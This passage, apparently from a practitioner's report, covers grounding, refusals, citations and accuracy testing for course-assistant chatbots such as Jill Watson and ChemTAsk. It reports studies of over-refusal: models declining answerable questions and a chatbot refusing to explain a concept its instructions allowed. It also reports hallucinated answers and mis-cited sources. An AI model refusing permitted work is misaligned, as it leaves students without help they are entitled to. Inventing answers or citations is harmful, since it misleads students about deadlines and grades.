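Moving to the next batch helps when the right passage ranks eleventh, but it also gives the model more chances to answer a question that the materials do not cover. If ChatGPT wrongly answered from an irrelevant batch 3% of the time, and errors were independent across batches, the chance of at least one wrong answer in four attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%.

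In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found a similar effect in 27 models. They asked about the video game Minecraft, including features added after the date of the documents the models could search. The models reported lacking the answer more often with one round of retrieval than with none in 38 of 40 configurations. Allowing a model to request up to two more rounds made these reports less frequent in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Jill Watson's software moves on to more passages without a request from the model, so the effect may differ in size. A builder can measure it by running the same unanswerable questions with one batch of passages and with four.

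The wording of a refusal matters too. When Thakur and colleagues asked one model about a type of horse armour that its documents did not mention, it replied that the item did not exist and would therefore give no protection. A course assistant could similarly tell a student that there is no Assignment 5 because the retrieved passages don't mention one. A good refusal says that the approved materials do not contain the answer and suggests where to look, as the rubric reply does.

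Jill Watson's test for refusals could reject a correct answer. If the syllabus tells students to email the staff for an extension, the correct answer suggests contacting the staff. ChatGPT could classify that answer as a refusal, and the software would discard it and try the next batch.

A refusal instruction also covers only whether the passages contain enough information, not whether that information is correct. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. When told to refuse if the context was insufficient, they answered no more than 3% of questions whose answers were missing. When Setiawan changed a passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A larger model might detect a false statement about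 a famous singer, but its training gives it no way to detect that a course deadline is out of date.

### What the entailment check tests

Jill Watson gives ChatGPT the five passages and the drafted answer, and prompts it to check whether the passages entail the answer, meaning that the answer follows logically from them. Every claim needs support, so for the Mini-Project 2 question the check covers the due date, the submission instructions and the division of the grade. One unsupported detail should be enough to trigger the warning.

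The check tests whether the retrieved passages support an answer, not whether the answer is accurate. A reply that repeats an outdated due date from the syllabus passes. A reply that includes a correct definition from ChatGPT's training fails if the passages do not support it.

Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to support with retrieved passages. In August 2023, a student asked Jill Watson which assignments were due that week, and it named a survey and said that no other assignments were due. Five retrieved passages can support the second claim only if they include the whole schedule, which is another reason to put the schedule in every prompt.

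In Jill Watson, the same model writes the draft and checks it. If ChatGPT misreads a badly formatted table while drafting, it may well misread the table again while checking. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models can also be lenient with their own work. Four models wrote test items and then judged them all. On one of the two test sets, models approved 91.0% of their own items on average, while other models approved 82.1%. However, Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own items than the other models were. Using a different model for the check would remove some shared errors.

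Another option is to compare the answer with the one the model gives without any passages. Setiawan tried refusing to answer whenever the two conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers. A separate entailment model kept more of the correct ones but failed when the passage and the answer from memory contained the same error. In a course, such a comparison could help with textbook facts but would do little for deadlines and grade weights, which the model has no memory of.

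Taneja and colleagues chose the checking prompt that caught the largest share of unsupported drafts, but they do not report how often it wrongly flags supported ones. Students who often see warnings above correct answers may learn to ignore the warnings. Even when a warning is justified, the false claim stays on the screen, as happened with the non-existent book in the 2023 trial.

Blocking the answer instead also has drawbacks. Shapiro and Lindemann tested this with an experimental version of CourseChat that had to quote its sources exactly. If a quotation did not match its source, or the answer cited a source that was not there, the software replaced the draft with a standard message about missing evidence. Of 12 test answers, nine passed, including one with a materially wrong claim. The software withheld the other three, although the materials contained enough to answer one of those questions.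 In the same test, the model turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee, a change of meaning that matching quotations cannot catch. The team did not put this version into use.

### How an assistant produces its citations

Jill Watson's software labels each passage in the prompt with its document and page, and ChatGPT cites a passage by copying its label into the answer. ChatGPT can copy the wrong label, or attach a passage's label to a claim that came from its training instead of the passage.

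*Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations* (Han and Emara, 2026) describes an assistant built into the online textbook of an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto. The software stores the chapter and section of every passage and gives the model the ten best passages. The model returns its answer with the names of the sections it used, and the software turns those names into links. A course teaching assistant who graded the answers judged 93% of them accurate and the references correct in 89% of cases. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that even a system designed around verifiable citations can give incorrect references.

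A third design, Disdoc (Doney, 2025), does not use the model to produce citations. Students in an advanced computer systems course at Virginia Tech used it through the chat platform Discord. For each question, the software posts excerpts from the four best-matching passages, each with a link to the full document. If the student has asked for a written answer, it appears in a separate post. The links come directly from the search, so the model cannot invent them. However, they do not show which passage, if any, supports each sentence of the answer.

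A valid link can therefore accompany an unsupported claim in all three designs. The link shows only that a document exists and, at best, that the model received it. The model may still have dropped a condition, combined two rules that apply to different assignments, or added a sentence of its own. These errors are harder to notice when the citation comes at the end of a reply. For example, "Syllabus, Page 13" follows several claims about Mini-Project 2, and a student who confirms the due date may assume that page 13 supports the rest.

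CourseChat's in-text citations each open a card showing an excerpt from the source and a relevance score. Shapiro and Lindemann stress that this score describes how well the passage matches the question, not how likely the answer is to be right. Students could easily confuse the two, so developers might do better to leave the score out.

### Whether students check the citations

Doney recorded every click on Disdoc's links for two weeks in spring 2024. Of the 340 students in the class, 227 took part and asked 1,099 questions. The software generated 4,396 links, four per question, and students clicked 112 times (2.55%). Clicks per question are a fairer measure, since a student might need only one of the four links, but there was still only about one click for every ten questions. Only 56 students, about a quarter of those taking part, clicked a link.

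The other students may still have checked the answers. Doney points out that the excerpts were already visible in the chat and that students may have had the assignment instructions open in another window. Students mostly clicked links to documents they were less likely to have at hand, such as lecture slides and past exams. Half of the ten students who clicked most opened the FAQ page for the current project, which students often did not know about. For these students, links may have been more useful for finding material than for verifying answers. Still, students asked for a written answer to 1,067 of the 1,099 questions, and Doney says some may have trusted those answers blindly.

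In a laboratory study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine general chatbots. Even though their task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

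Students may also prefer the assistant to the documents it cites. *BLADE* (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, 2026) describes an assistant that uses citations to guide students towards course materials. During quizzes in a language-processing course, students who could use both the assistant and the materials consistently chose the assistant.

Better presentation of evidence can encourage readers to check it. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers of research papers opened sources more often when the evidence unfolded inside the answer than when they used an ordinary document chatbot. A course assistant could likewise show the supporting sentence directly beneath each claim, so that students can check it quickly without searching through a page.

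Citations also help staff check answers. An instructor who reviews 20 replies a week can compare each one with its cited page in a minute or two and correct the source if it is out of date. The builder should rely on that review, rather than on students, to catch unsupported answers.

### The cost of a strict assistant

An assistant that never goes beyond its passages will refuse some questions it could have answered. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of those it could have answered from slightly altered passages. The same study's context-only prompt made models decline many answerable Minecraft questions in tests by Thakur and colleagues. Poor retrieval makes this worse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that unhelpful passages can lead models to refuse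 questions whose answers they know.

Keeping strictly to the retrieved passages can even produce false answers. One of Sovrano and Bacchelli's questions was about the difference between "self" and "yourself" in the programming language Smalltalk. The textbook rarely mentions "yourself", and the search missed those mentions. The smaller models, which kept closer to the passages, wrongly answered that "yourself" did not exist. The larger ones usually avoided the mistake by drawing on their training.

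Students may find a correct refusal unhelpful. One student asked Disdoc for the date and place of the final exam before the course had published them, and the assistant replied that it did not have the information. A student gave that reply the highest possible score for relevance and the lowest for helpfulness. Instructors who judge an assistant by its average rating will therefore penalise it for refusing correctly.

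Frustrated students can also turn to another chatbot. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) describes a programming experiment in which 20 of 132 students did so. The most common complaints were that the assistant gave too little support or was too general or inflexible. The experiment varied teaching style, not grounding, but refusals could also drive students to other chatbots. A student who takes a refused question to a general chatbot may still get a hallucinated answer, even though the course assistant avoided giving one.

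The other drawback is that answers may read like the textbook the student has already failed to understand. In an early study, *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 real questions from school mathematics students. The prompt either included no textbook section, included one and said it might help if relevant, or, most strictly, told the model to reference the section's content. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked answers from the second prompt highest, and ranked answers from the strictest prompt about the same as those written without the textbook.

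This result is weaker evidence against grounding than it may seem. The raters were not students, and only a third of the retrieved sections were even partly relevant to the question, so the strictest prompt often required the model to use an irrelevant section. Levonian and colleagues found no significant relationship between relevance and the rankings, though they agreed poorly with each other on which sections were relevant. The raters also did not find the preferred answers noticeably more grounded than those written without the textbook, so they must have preferred them for some other reason.

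More recent work suggests that a builder can improve grounding without making answers less popular. Sovrano and Bacchelli asked 165 people with programming experience to rate explanations from two of their models. Ratings of satisfaction, relevance and perceived correctness did not drop significantly when the models searched for background passages. The study may have missed a small drop, and the raters were not studying for a course. Still, finding better evidence, as Sovrano and Bacchelli did, seems a safer way to improve grounding than giving the model firmer instructions about the passages it already has, as Levonian and colleagues did.

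It is unclear how much the instruction to stay within the retrieved passages worsens answers when the right passages are in the prompt. Canedo tried to measure this, but the strict and permissive prompts produced answers in different formats, and which prompt scored higher depended on how the scoring handled those formats.

An assistant can be stricter with some types of question than others. Dates, grade weights and policies exist only in the course documents, so the assistant should refuse to answer if it cannot find them. For a conceptual question, it could explain from the passages first and then add a clearly labelled part from the model's general knowledge. This would help when the approved materials do not cover a question, as happens when students ask Han and Emara's assistant for general debugging strategies. Jill Watson already sorts questions by type before answering, so a similar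 system would need only one more category. Any promise that answers stay within the approved materials would not cover the labelled part, and the instructor should decide whether to allow it.

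## Testing accuracy before and after students use the assistant

Instructions and entailment checks reduce unsupported answers, but they do not measure how often the assistant is right. To measure that, a builder needs a set of questions with known answers and people to grade the replies. The builder can reuse the questions whenever the assistant changes.

### Choosing questions and writing reference answers

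The best test questions are ones that students have asked. *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning*, by Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues, describes JeepyTA, an assistant that drafted forum replies in a graduate course on educational data mining. Its builders used forum questions from the previous three runs of the course to write 279 question-and-answer pairs for it to search. Builders can also use past forum questions to test an assistant, but they must keep the test questions out of the collection it searches. Otherwise the assistant could pass by finding a ready-made answer.

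Test questions should keep the students' typing errors and vague wording, and some should be follow-ups that make sense only after an earlier message. The mix of question types should match what students ask, because an assistant can answer questions about definitions well but still get deadlines wrong. If a course is too new to have an archive of student questions, former students or human teaching assistants can write the test questions.

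Questions that a language model can answer without the course materials are a poor test of the assistant. In *Comparative Performance of GPT-4, RAG-Augmented GPT-4, and Students in MOOCs*, Miladi, Psyché and Lemire tested GPT-4 with and without retrieval on 33 exercises from a French-language online course on artificial intelligence. One exercise, which GPT-4 could answer without the course, asked whether it is true that an intelligent agent cannot adapt its actions to its environment.

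Miladi and colleagues report 85% accuracy with retrieval and 81% without. These figures appear to be averages of the percentages for four types of exercise, so the four matching exercises count for as much as the 14 fill-in-the-blank ones. Both versions gave 27 correct answers out of 33, according to the paper's counts. A builder can run the whole test once with no passages in the prompt to find the questions the model already answers correctly, then replace most of them with questions that depend on the course.

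The test also needs questions whose answers aren't in the approved materials. These should be questions a student might plausibly ask, such as what is in a rubric the instructor hasn't published or where an exam will be held before it has a room. An assistant that refuses off-topic questions, such as a request for the weather forecast, may still make up answers about the course.

For each question, someone who knows the course writes a reference answer before seeing the assistant's reply, so that a fluent reply cannot influence it. The reference answer lists the facts a correct reply must contain, the document and page where they appear, and the date the writer checked them. For an unanswerable question, the reference answer is a refusal.

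Builders usually adjust prompts and similarity thresholds until the test results improve, which can make an assistant look better than it is. To avoid this, they can randomly split the questions in half, use one half while making changes, and keep the other for the final test.

### Grading the answers

A single mark for each answer does not show where a failure began. Three separate scores do.

| Score | What the grader decides | What the grader needs |
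|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Did the search find the passages that contain the answer? | The page listed in the reference answer |
| Grounding | Do the retrieved passages support every claim in the reply? | The passages the model received |
| Accuracy | Is the reply correct for this course now? | The reference answer |

When a reply is grounded in the course materials but inaccurate, such as one that repeats an old deadline, the builder should correct the document, not the prompt. The grading rules should also cover partly correct replies. For example, the builder might fail a reply for one wrong date but not for omitting a detail the student didn't ask about.

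Two people should grade the replies independently. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a good model, although it covers grading for teaching quality rather than accuracy. Two graduate students in education first graded 20 sample forum replies and discussed their differences, which led the researchers to clarify the grading rules. The students then graded 600 replies separately, with an agreement check after the first 80. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed by one point in 11.2% of cases and by two points in 1.8%. They settled the two-point differences by discussing them with one of the researchers.

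The builder should report how well the graders agreed. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because two people who pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. A low value usually means the grading rules are unclear. Suppose two graders each pass 70 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. If each had passed 70% at random, both would pass 49% of answers (0.7 × 0.7) and both would fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76.

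Language models can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but their grades need checking too. Li and colleagues built automatic graders using some of their human ratings. The graders were reliable when judging simpler teaching skills in replies like those they were built from, but did poorly on more advanced skills and on other kinds of replies. Accuracy may be easier to grade automatically than teaching quality, because the model can compare each reply with a reference answer. A builder should still have people grade a sample of replies from the same course and check how often the model agrees with them.

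### Scoring refusals

A test that counts only correct answers rewards an assistant for guessing, as does the language model scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The invented example below compares two assistants on 100 questions, 80 of which can be answered from the approved materials. Assistant A answers every question, while Assistant B refuses some.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
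| **80 answerable questions** | | |
| Right answer | 72 | 66 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 4 |
| **20 unanswerable questions** | | |
| Refusal | 0 | 15 |
| Invented answer | 20 | 5 |

Assistant A gives more right answers than Assistant B (72 against 66), but also more wrong ones (28 against 9). Wrong answers make up 28% of A's 100 answers and 12% of B's 75. If correct refusals count as successes, B scores 81 and A still scores 72.

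B's lead depends on how often students ask questions that the materials cannot answer. A gets 90% of answerable questions right and B gets 82.5%, while on unanswerable questions A succeeds 0% of the time and B 75%. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, their overall success rates are:

A: 0.9 × (1 − u)

B: 0.825 × (1 − u) + 0.75 × u

B does better when u is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If a fifth of the test questions are unanswerable, the test will therefore overstate how well B would do in a course where students hardly ever ask such questions. The builder can estimate the real share from the forum archive and recalculate the totals.

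These totals also give an unnecessary refusal the same weight as a wrong answer. In most courses a wrong answer is worse, because a student who gets a refusal can ask the staff, but one who gets a false deadline has no reason to. It is best to report all the numbers in the table and let the instructor judge which assistant suits the course.

### The Jill Watson test

Taneja and colleagues' test of Jill Watson followed much of this procedure. Four students wrote the 150 questions from the materials of a course on artificial intelligence, and deliberately included some that the materials could not answer, for which the reference answer was "I don't know". Human annotators compared each reply with the reference answer and passed or failed it, with a kappa of 0.76. They then classified the failures.

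The researchers put the same questions to the older Jill Watson and to OpenAI's Assistants service, a ready-made tool for building chatbots that search uploaded files. The new Jill Watson and the OpenAI service used the same version of GPT-3.5, so the difference between them must come from how they prepared the documents, searched them and instructed the model.

The counts below follow from the paper's percentages. One answer can appear in several of the last three rows.

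| | New Jill Watson | OpenAI Assistants | Older Jill Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 115 (76.7%) | 47 (31.3%) | 39 (26.0%) |
| Failed | 35 | 103 | 111 |
| Harmful | 2 | 17 | Not classified |
| Wrong or confusing | 22 | 75 | 67 |
| Probably based on irrelevant passages | 20 | 70 | Not classified |

An answer counted as harmful if it was misleading in a way that could hurt the student. The paper gives each kind of failure as a percentage of failed answers, not of all answers. Harmful answers made up 5.7% of Jill Watson's failures, which is 2 of 150 answers, or 1.3%. They made up 16.5% of the OpenAI service's failures, which is 17 of 150 answers, or 11.3%. Georgia Tech misreads a similar figure in its own summary, which says the service's harmful failures occurred "14.4% of the time" when 14.4% is their share of the service's failures.

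That summary and the 2024 account by Goel both give pass rates of 78.7% for Jill Watson and 30.7% for the OpenAI service, slightly different from those in the paper. On 150 questions, these differences amount to three answers for Jill Watson and one for the OpenAI service, so the comparison hardly changes. The summary's headline claim that Jill Watson "Outperforms ChatGPT in Real Classrooms" is a bigger problem, because the accuracy comparison used questions written for the test rather than questions from a class.

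A different set of 150 questions would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, is about 69% to 83% for Jill Watson's 76.7% and about 24% to 39% for the OpenAI service. Chance in the choice of questions therefore can't explain the difference between them. The interval for harmful answers, 0.4% to 4.7%, is wide relative to the result. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many questions.

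The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias in the questions, which the four writers may have made easier or clearer than those students ask. The paper also reports a single pass rate for answerable and unanswerable questions, so readers cannot tell how much of Jill Watson's advantage came from correctly refusing to answer.

Georgia Tech also quotes an accuracy range of 75% to 97% for Jill Watson, which comes from separate tests before launch on several sets of artificial questions for the artificial intelligence course and for an English course at a technical college. The results varied with the source of the answers. Goel reports that Jill Watson got about 75–80% of questions right when the answer was in a syllabus, and typically more than 90% when it was in a textbook. For a textbook on introductory programming, it got about 95% right.

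Goel does not explain why syllabi scored lowest. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 had already learned much of the textbook content in training and could fill gaps in the retrieved passages, which it could not do for a grade weight or due date. The weakest results were for the questions where a mistake can directly lower a student's marks, and an overall score would not show this. If an assistant got 78% of syllabus questions and 94% of textbook questions right, it would score 86% on an even mix, but about 91% if only a fifth of the questions were about the syllabus.

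### Results from other course assistants

The percentages reported for other assistants look comparable with Jill Watson's but measure different things. JeepyTA's looks the worst. In fall 2023 it used GPT-3.5, and staff reviewed every draft before students could see it. Liu and colleagues excluded greetings, assignment submissions and other posts that needed no answer, which left 89 drafts replying to questions. Staff approved 22 of them, or 25%.

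However, this approval rate measures how often staff would post a reply to the class unchanged, which is a higher standard than being correct. Staff rejected some correct drafts because they were long-winded or because the instructor wanted to emphasise something else. Other drafts failed because JeepyTA could not open the links or images in a student's post.

*Using a RAG-enhanced large language model in a virtual teaching assistant role* (Németh, Tátrai and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant in Budapest for people preparing for the entrance exam to a master's course in statistics. The assistant used GPT-4 and two textbooks. An instructor with seven years' teaching experience graded its replies to a random selection of the applicants' questions, and judged 76% fully correct, 17% mostly correct and 6% misleading. Its accuracy was therefore 76%, or 93% if mostly correct replies are counted.

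Németh and colleagues started with 252 questions. They excluded 18 that were not academic and eight that the assistant failed to answer, which would leave 226, but they report analysing 238 replies. Counting the eight unanswered questions as failures would lower the 76% by two or three points.

Neumann, Yin and Sowe (2025), in *An LLM-Driven Chatbot in Higher Education for Databases and Information Systems*, report that MoodleBot, an assistant built into the Moodle LMS, was 88% accurate in a study with 46 students. They also call for better automated fact-checking. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the number of questions tested, because the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way on 100 questions and about 13 on 25.

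*Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 116 students in two engineering courses used an assistant for circuit analysis and signal processing in fall 2025. The researchers graded 260 of the 27,242 exchanges by hand and found 94.2% factually accurate. The other 15 contradicted the problem or the principles of the subject. Xie and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the model's difficulty checking numbers and technical facts without other tools. If the sample was typical, about 1,600 exchanges over the term contained a factual error.

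Only 65 of the 260 exchanges were open questions and answers. In the rest, the assistant gave feedback on a student's solution or offered hints for a homework problem. A hint such as "Which law applies here?" contains fewer facts that could be wrong than a full explanation, so the assistant might score lower on open questions alone. The sample consisted of whole conversations, which gave the grader the context of each reply. But one misunderstanding can lead to errors in several replies in a conversation, so the 260 exchanges provide less information than 260 unrelated ones would.

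The most demanding comparison so far, reported in *Large Language Models for Education* (Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues, 2025), tested an assistant against human teaching assistants. The researchers built the assistant, ChemTAsk, for a graduate course in biological chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania. Students emailed questions, and GPT-4-turbo answered them using the course's papers and lecture transcripts. After the course, the researchers chose 50 of these questions. Five people who had worked as teaching assistants each answered ten, with up to 30 minutes per question. Three graders with graduate training in the subject then rated each answer from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it.

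ChemTAsk averaged 4.7 for correctness and 4.5 for recognising what the student wanted, compared with 4.5 and 4.2 for the humans. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The humans did better on questions about details covered in class, and ChemTAsk did better on questions that needed creativity or knowledge of several fields. On one question, ChemTAsk retrieved an unhelpful document and explained unrelated concepts. A journal article on the same pilot, by Perez, Shimogawa and Chang (2026), calls the assistant TAsk and reports 33 participants. It also found that the assistant did significantly better on overall correctness, while the humans were better at fitting answers to the course.

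The graders may have guessed which answers came from the assistant, because GPT-4-turbo used headings and lists that the humans did not. They also agreed with each other less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the humans'. Perez and colleagues suggest that the tidy layout may have impressed some graders, while others may have distrusted anything that looked like AI. Anyone repeating the comparison could remove the formatting from all the answers first. The human scores also have a limitation, because one question came from the final exam and was too long for the human teaching assistant to answer in the time allowed.

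| Assistant | Replies graded | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Watson (GPT-3.5) | 150, to questions written for the test | Human annotators | 76.7% passed |
| JeepyTA (GPT-3.5) | 89, to forum questions | Course staff | 25% approved for posting |
| Budapest exam assistant (GPT-4) | 238, to applicants' questions | One instructor | 76% fully correct |
| Engineering assistant | 260, mostly feedback and hints | Hand-graded by the researchers | 94.2% passed for factual accuracy |
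| ChemTAsk (GPT-4-turbo) | 50, to students' questions | Three graders per answer, not told the source | 4.7 out of 5 for correctness |

These results cannot be used to rank the assistants. The engineering assistant's 94.2% does not mean that it is more accurate than the Budapest one, because replies the Budapest instructor graded "mostly correct" might have passed under the engineering test's grading rules. The questions also differed in difficulty, and only some tests included unanswerable ones. To compare two assistants, a builder has to give both the same questions and documents and have the same people grade the replies, as Taneja and colleagues did.

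### Using general tests of grounding

Most of these results come from models that are several generations old. General tests of newer models can help a builder choose which ones to try, if the test resembles the assistant's work. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon has a low hallucination rate on questions answered from memory, but that does not show whether it would keep to a syllabus in its prompt.

The 2026 experiments with supplied text come closer. Canedo's result for short facts probably applies to questions such as "How much is the midterm worth?", since the model only has to copy a fact from a passage. Sovrano and Bacchelli tested explanations only with older models, so their result doesn't show how a current one would explain recursion from a particular set of lecture notes.

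General tests also miss many of the problems that arise in a course. They usually supply documents as clean text, whereas a course assistant must find the right passage among badly extracted tables and old announcements. They cannot test whether a document is still correct.

A builder can measure the model's performance separately from the search's by running some of the course questions twice, once with the normal search and once with the right passages added to the prompt by hand. Suppose an assistant answers 78 of 100 questions correctly with its own search and 93 with hand-picked passages. Better retrieval could then add about 15 correct answers, while the remaining seven failures need a different model, a better prompt or clearer documents. Repeating the second run with several models shows which one stays closest to the course materials, without building a new search system for each.

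### Checking answers after launch

Students will ask questions that the initial test did not include, so testing has to continue during the term. The software must save each conversation, the passages the model received and the version of each document. Without these records, a reviewer cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the search, the model or an outdated page.

Szabó, Németh and Tátrai, in *Rethinking University Learning*, describe this kind of review for a Hungarian system that more than 2,000 students at 13 universities have used since 2023. The system records each exchange with its time, course and retrieved passages. Instructors then divide the exchanges into groups and grade a random selection from each, which is called a stratified random sample. In a single course, the groups could be deadlines, policies, concepts and refusals. This ensures that the sample includes less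 common types of question, but the reviewer must weight each group by its share of all exchanges when calculating the overall error rate.

Small samples often miss rare errors. If 1% of replies contain a certain kind of mistake, a weekly sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Over a 15-week term, the 300 sampled replies have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a reviewer finds no harmful answers among those 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an assistant with as many exchanges as the engineering assistant would give about 270 harmful answers.

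Reviewers should check replies against the sources, not just read them for plausibility. During the ChemTAsk pilot, one researcher monitored the exchanges and saw no obvious factual errors, although some replies did not address the question. But when instructors marked work that students had copied from the assistant, they sometimes found significant errors in its answers. Perez and colleagues also found the monitoring difficult and time-consuming.

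The researchers tried to reduce this work by having a model answer the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. Large differences can be a sign that the model invented an answer. Some of the most uncertain replies were possible inventions, while others were responses to questions with several valid answers. A reviewer could use this method to choose which extra replies to read. It will not catch an outdated deadline, because the model will give the same wrong date every time.

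Students can help by reporting errors, and *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* describes an assistant with a feedback loop for students. A button under each reply is enough if the reports reach someone who can correct the source. But the number of reports is a poor measure of accuracy, because students who ask a question probably don't already know the right answer. Students in the ChemTAsk pilot generally thought its answers were correct, even though expert graders found errors in some of them.

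Students sometimes correct the assistant in conversation without reporting the mistake elsewhere. When a student asked Jill Watson about the RPM project, it expanded RPM as "Resource Planning and Management". The student replied that this was wrong, and Jill Watson then gave the correct name, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Searching the logs for replies such as "that's not right" can uncover such mistakes. Each confirmed mistake should go into the test set with a correct reference answer.

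The builder should rerun the test after any change to the language model, the prompt, the embedding model or the way the software divides documents. Even a small change to the prompt's wording can affect accuracy. Perez and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3 8B, 40 multiple-choice questions, each with one retrieved section of text. It got 45% right with their original prompt and typically about 65% with prompts that ChatGPT had written. The cheaper OpenAI model they tested was much less sensitive to the wording. JeepyTA now lets instructors choose among several language models, each of which needs its own test.

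When a document changes, the reference answers that depend on it must change too. If an instructor moves a deadline and nobody updates the test, the assistant will pass only by giving the old date. The page recorded with each reference answer shows which answers to check. For a small change, such as a new exam room, it may be enough to rerun the questions about that document and a few others.

After a change, the builder should compare results on individual questions as well as totals. In an invented example, an assistant passes 115 of 150 questions with one model and 103 with its replacement. Fifteen questions changed from pass to fail and only three from fail to pass. If both models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. This is evidence that the replacement is worse, even though the ranges of uncertainty for the two totals, 69–83% and 61–76%,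 overlap. The builder should keep the old model while finding out what the 15 questions have in common.

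## Errors that remain and how to recognise them

A test shows how often an assistant is wrong, but to fix an error the builder has to find the stage where it began. Taneja and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in a system like Jill Watson, because each stage uses the previous stage's output.

### How errors multiply across stages

The example below uses invented rates to follow 1,000 questions that the materials can answer. Each rate applies only to the questions that got through the earlier stages.

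| Stage | Invented success rate | Questions lost | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the question correctly | 97% | 30 | 970 |
| Retrieving the right passage | 90% | 97 | 873 |
| Answering correctly from it | 95% | 44 | 829 |

The assistant answers about 83% of questions correctly (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95), although no stage fails more than one time in ten. More than half of the failures happen during retrieval. Halving the retrieval errors would raise accuracy to about 88%, compared with about 85% from halving the answering errors.

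The calculation leaves out lucky recoveries, such as when the search fails but the model still answers correctly from its training. It also assumes that the documents are right. If 2% of the remaining answers repeat a false or outdated statement, the true total falls to about 81%. A test whose reference answers come from the same documents will still show 83%.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

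In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) concluded from three projects, one of them in education, that builders can validate such a system only while it is in use. The logs are therefore the main evidence. Besides corrections, reviewers can look for students who say they are confused or frustrated, as Xie and colleagues did.

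The reviewer needs the saved passages and documents, the category the software gave each question, and the completed question it searched for.

| What the log and documents show | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The software turned the question away without searching | It sorted a relevant question as irrelevant |
| The answer is in the documents but not in the retrieved passages | The search missed it |
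| The answer is nowhere in the documents, but the reply gives one | The model supplied it |
| The passages cover something similar, and the reply applies it to what the student asked about | The passages were related but insufficient |
| The student asked about a chapter, and the passages come from a few pages | The question needed the whole chapter |
| The stored passage differs from the original page | Extraction garbled the text |
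| Two documents give different answers | One is out of date, or they conflict |
| The reply, passage and original page agree, but an expert says they are wrong | The approved source is wrong |

Checking that citations lead to real sources will not separate supported replies from faulty ones. Shapiro and Lindemann examined ten CourseChat replies chosen as diagnostic cases, and every citation led to a real source. Three replies were fully supported, one was partly supported, and two contradicted their sources. In the other four, the search had missed evidence that was in the collection.

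### Relevant questions sorted as irrelevant

Jill Watson classifies a question by its wording before it searches. Suppose a student writes, "My laptop died and I'm at my sister's until Thursday. Am I in trouble?" The student is asking about late submission without mentioning an assignment, so the software could classify the question as irrelevant and send its fixed request to rephrase. The log would show no retrieved passages, and the student might rephrase the question or leave.

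Sorting can also cause a question to be handled in the wrong way. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classified failures in 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college educators had set up. In one example from its guide to the categories, a student asks about the syllabus and gets a series of guiding questions, as if the student were trying to understand a concept. In another, a chatbot refuses to explain what a p-value is, although its instructions allow it to explain concepts.

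One remedy is to search whenever the category is in doubt and refuse only if the passages contain no answer. This lets more unsuitable messages through and uses more requests, since Jill Watson makes ten requests to ChatGPT when it refuses after a full search. A first step that avoids these extra requests is to read the rejected questions each week and add the wrongly rejected ones as examples to the sorting prompt, which in Jill Watson had only one example per category.

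### The search misses a passage that exists

In the exchange about the RPM project, the student asked for introductory resources other than the project descriptions. Jill Watson answered that there were some and pointed to a lesson on "RPM (Resource Planning and Management)". After the student objected, it replied that RPM in the course material stood for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual reasoning.

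If the second reply was right about the course material, the correct name was in it all along. The first search may have missed it, leaving the model to guess what the three letters meant. Or the passage with the name may have been in the prompt and the model failed to use it. Taneja and colleagues print the conversation without the retrieved passages, so readers can't tell which happened. A builder with the logs could check by comparing the passages retrieved for the two turns.

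A beginner would probably not have objected, because noticing the mistake required knowing the project's correct name, and someone looking for an introduction to a project may not know what its name stands for. The wrong name also sounded plausible, since planning was a topic in the course and another student had asked Jill Watson about a planning method. The mistake appeared in brackets, in a reply that otherwise answered the question.

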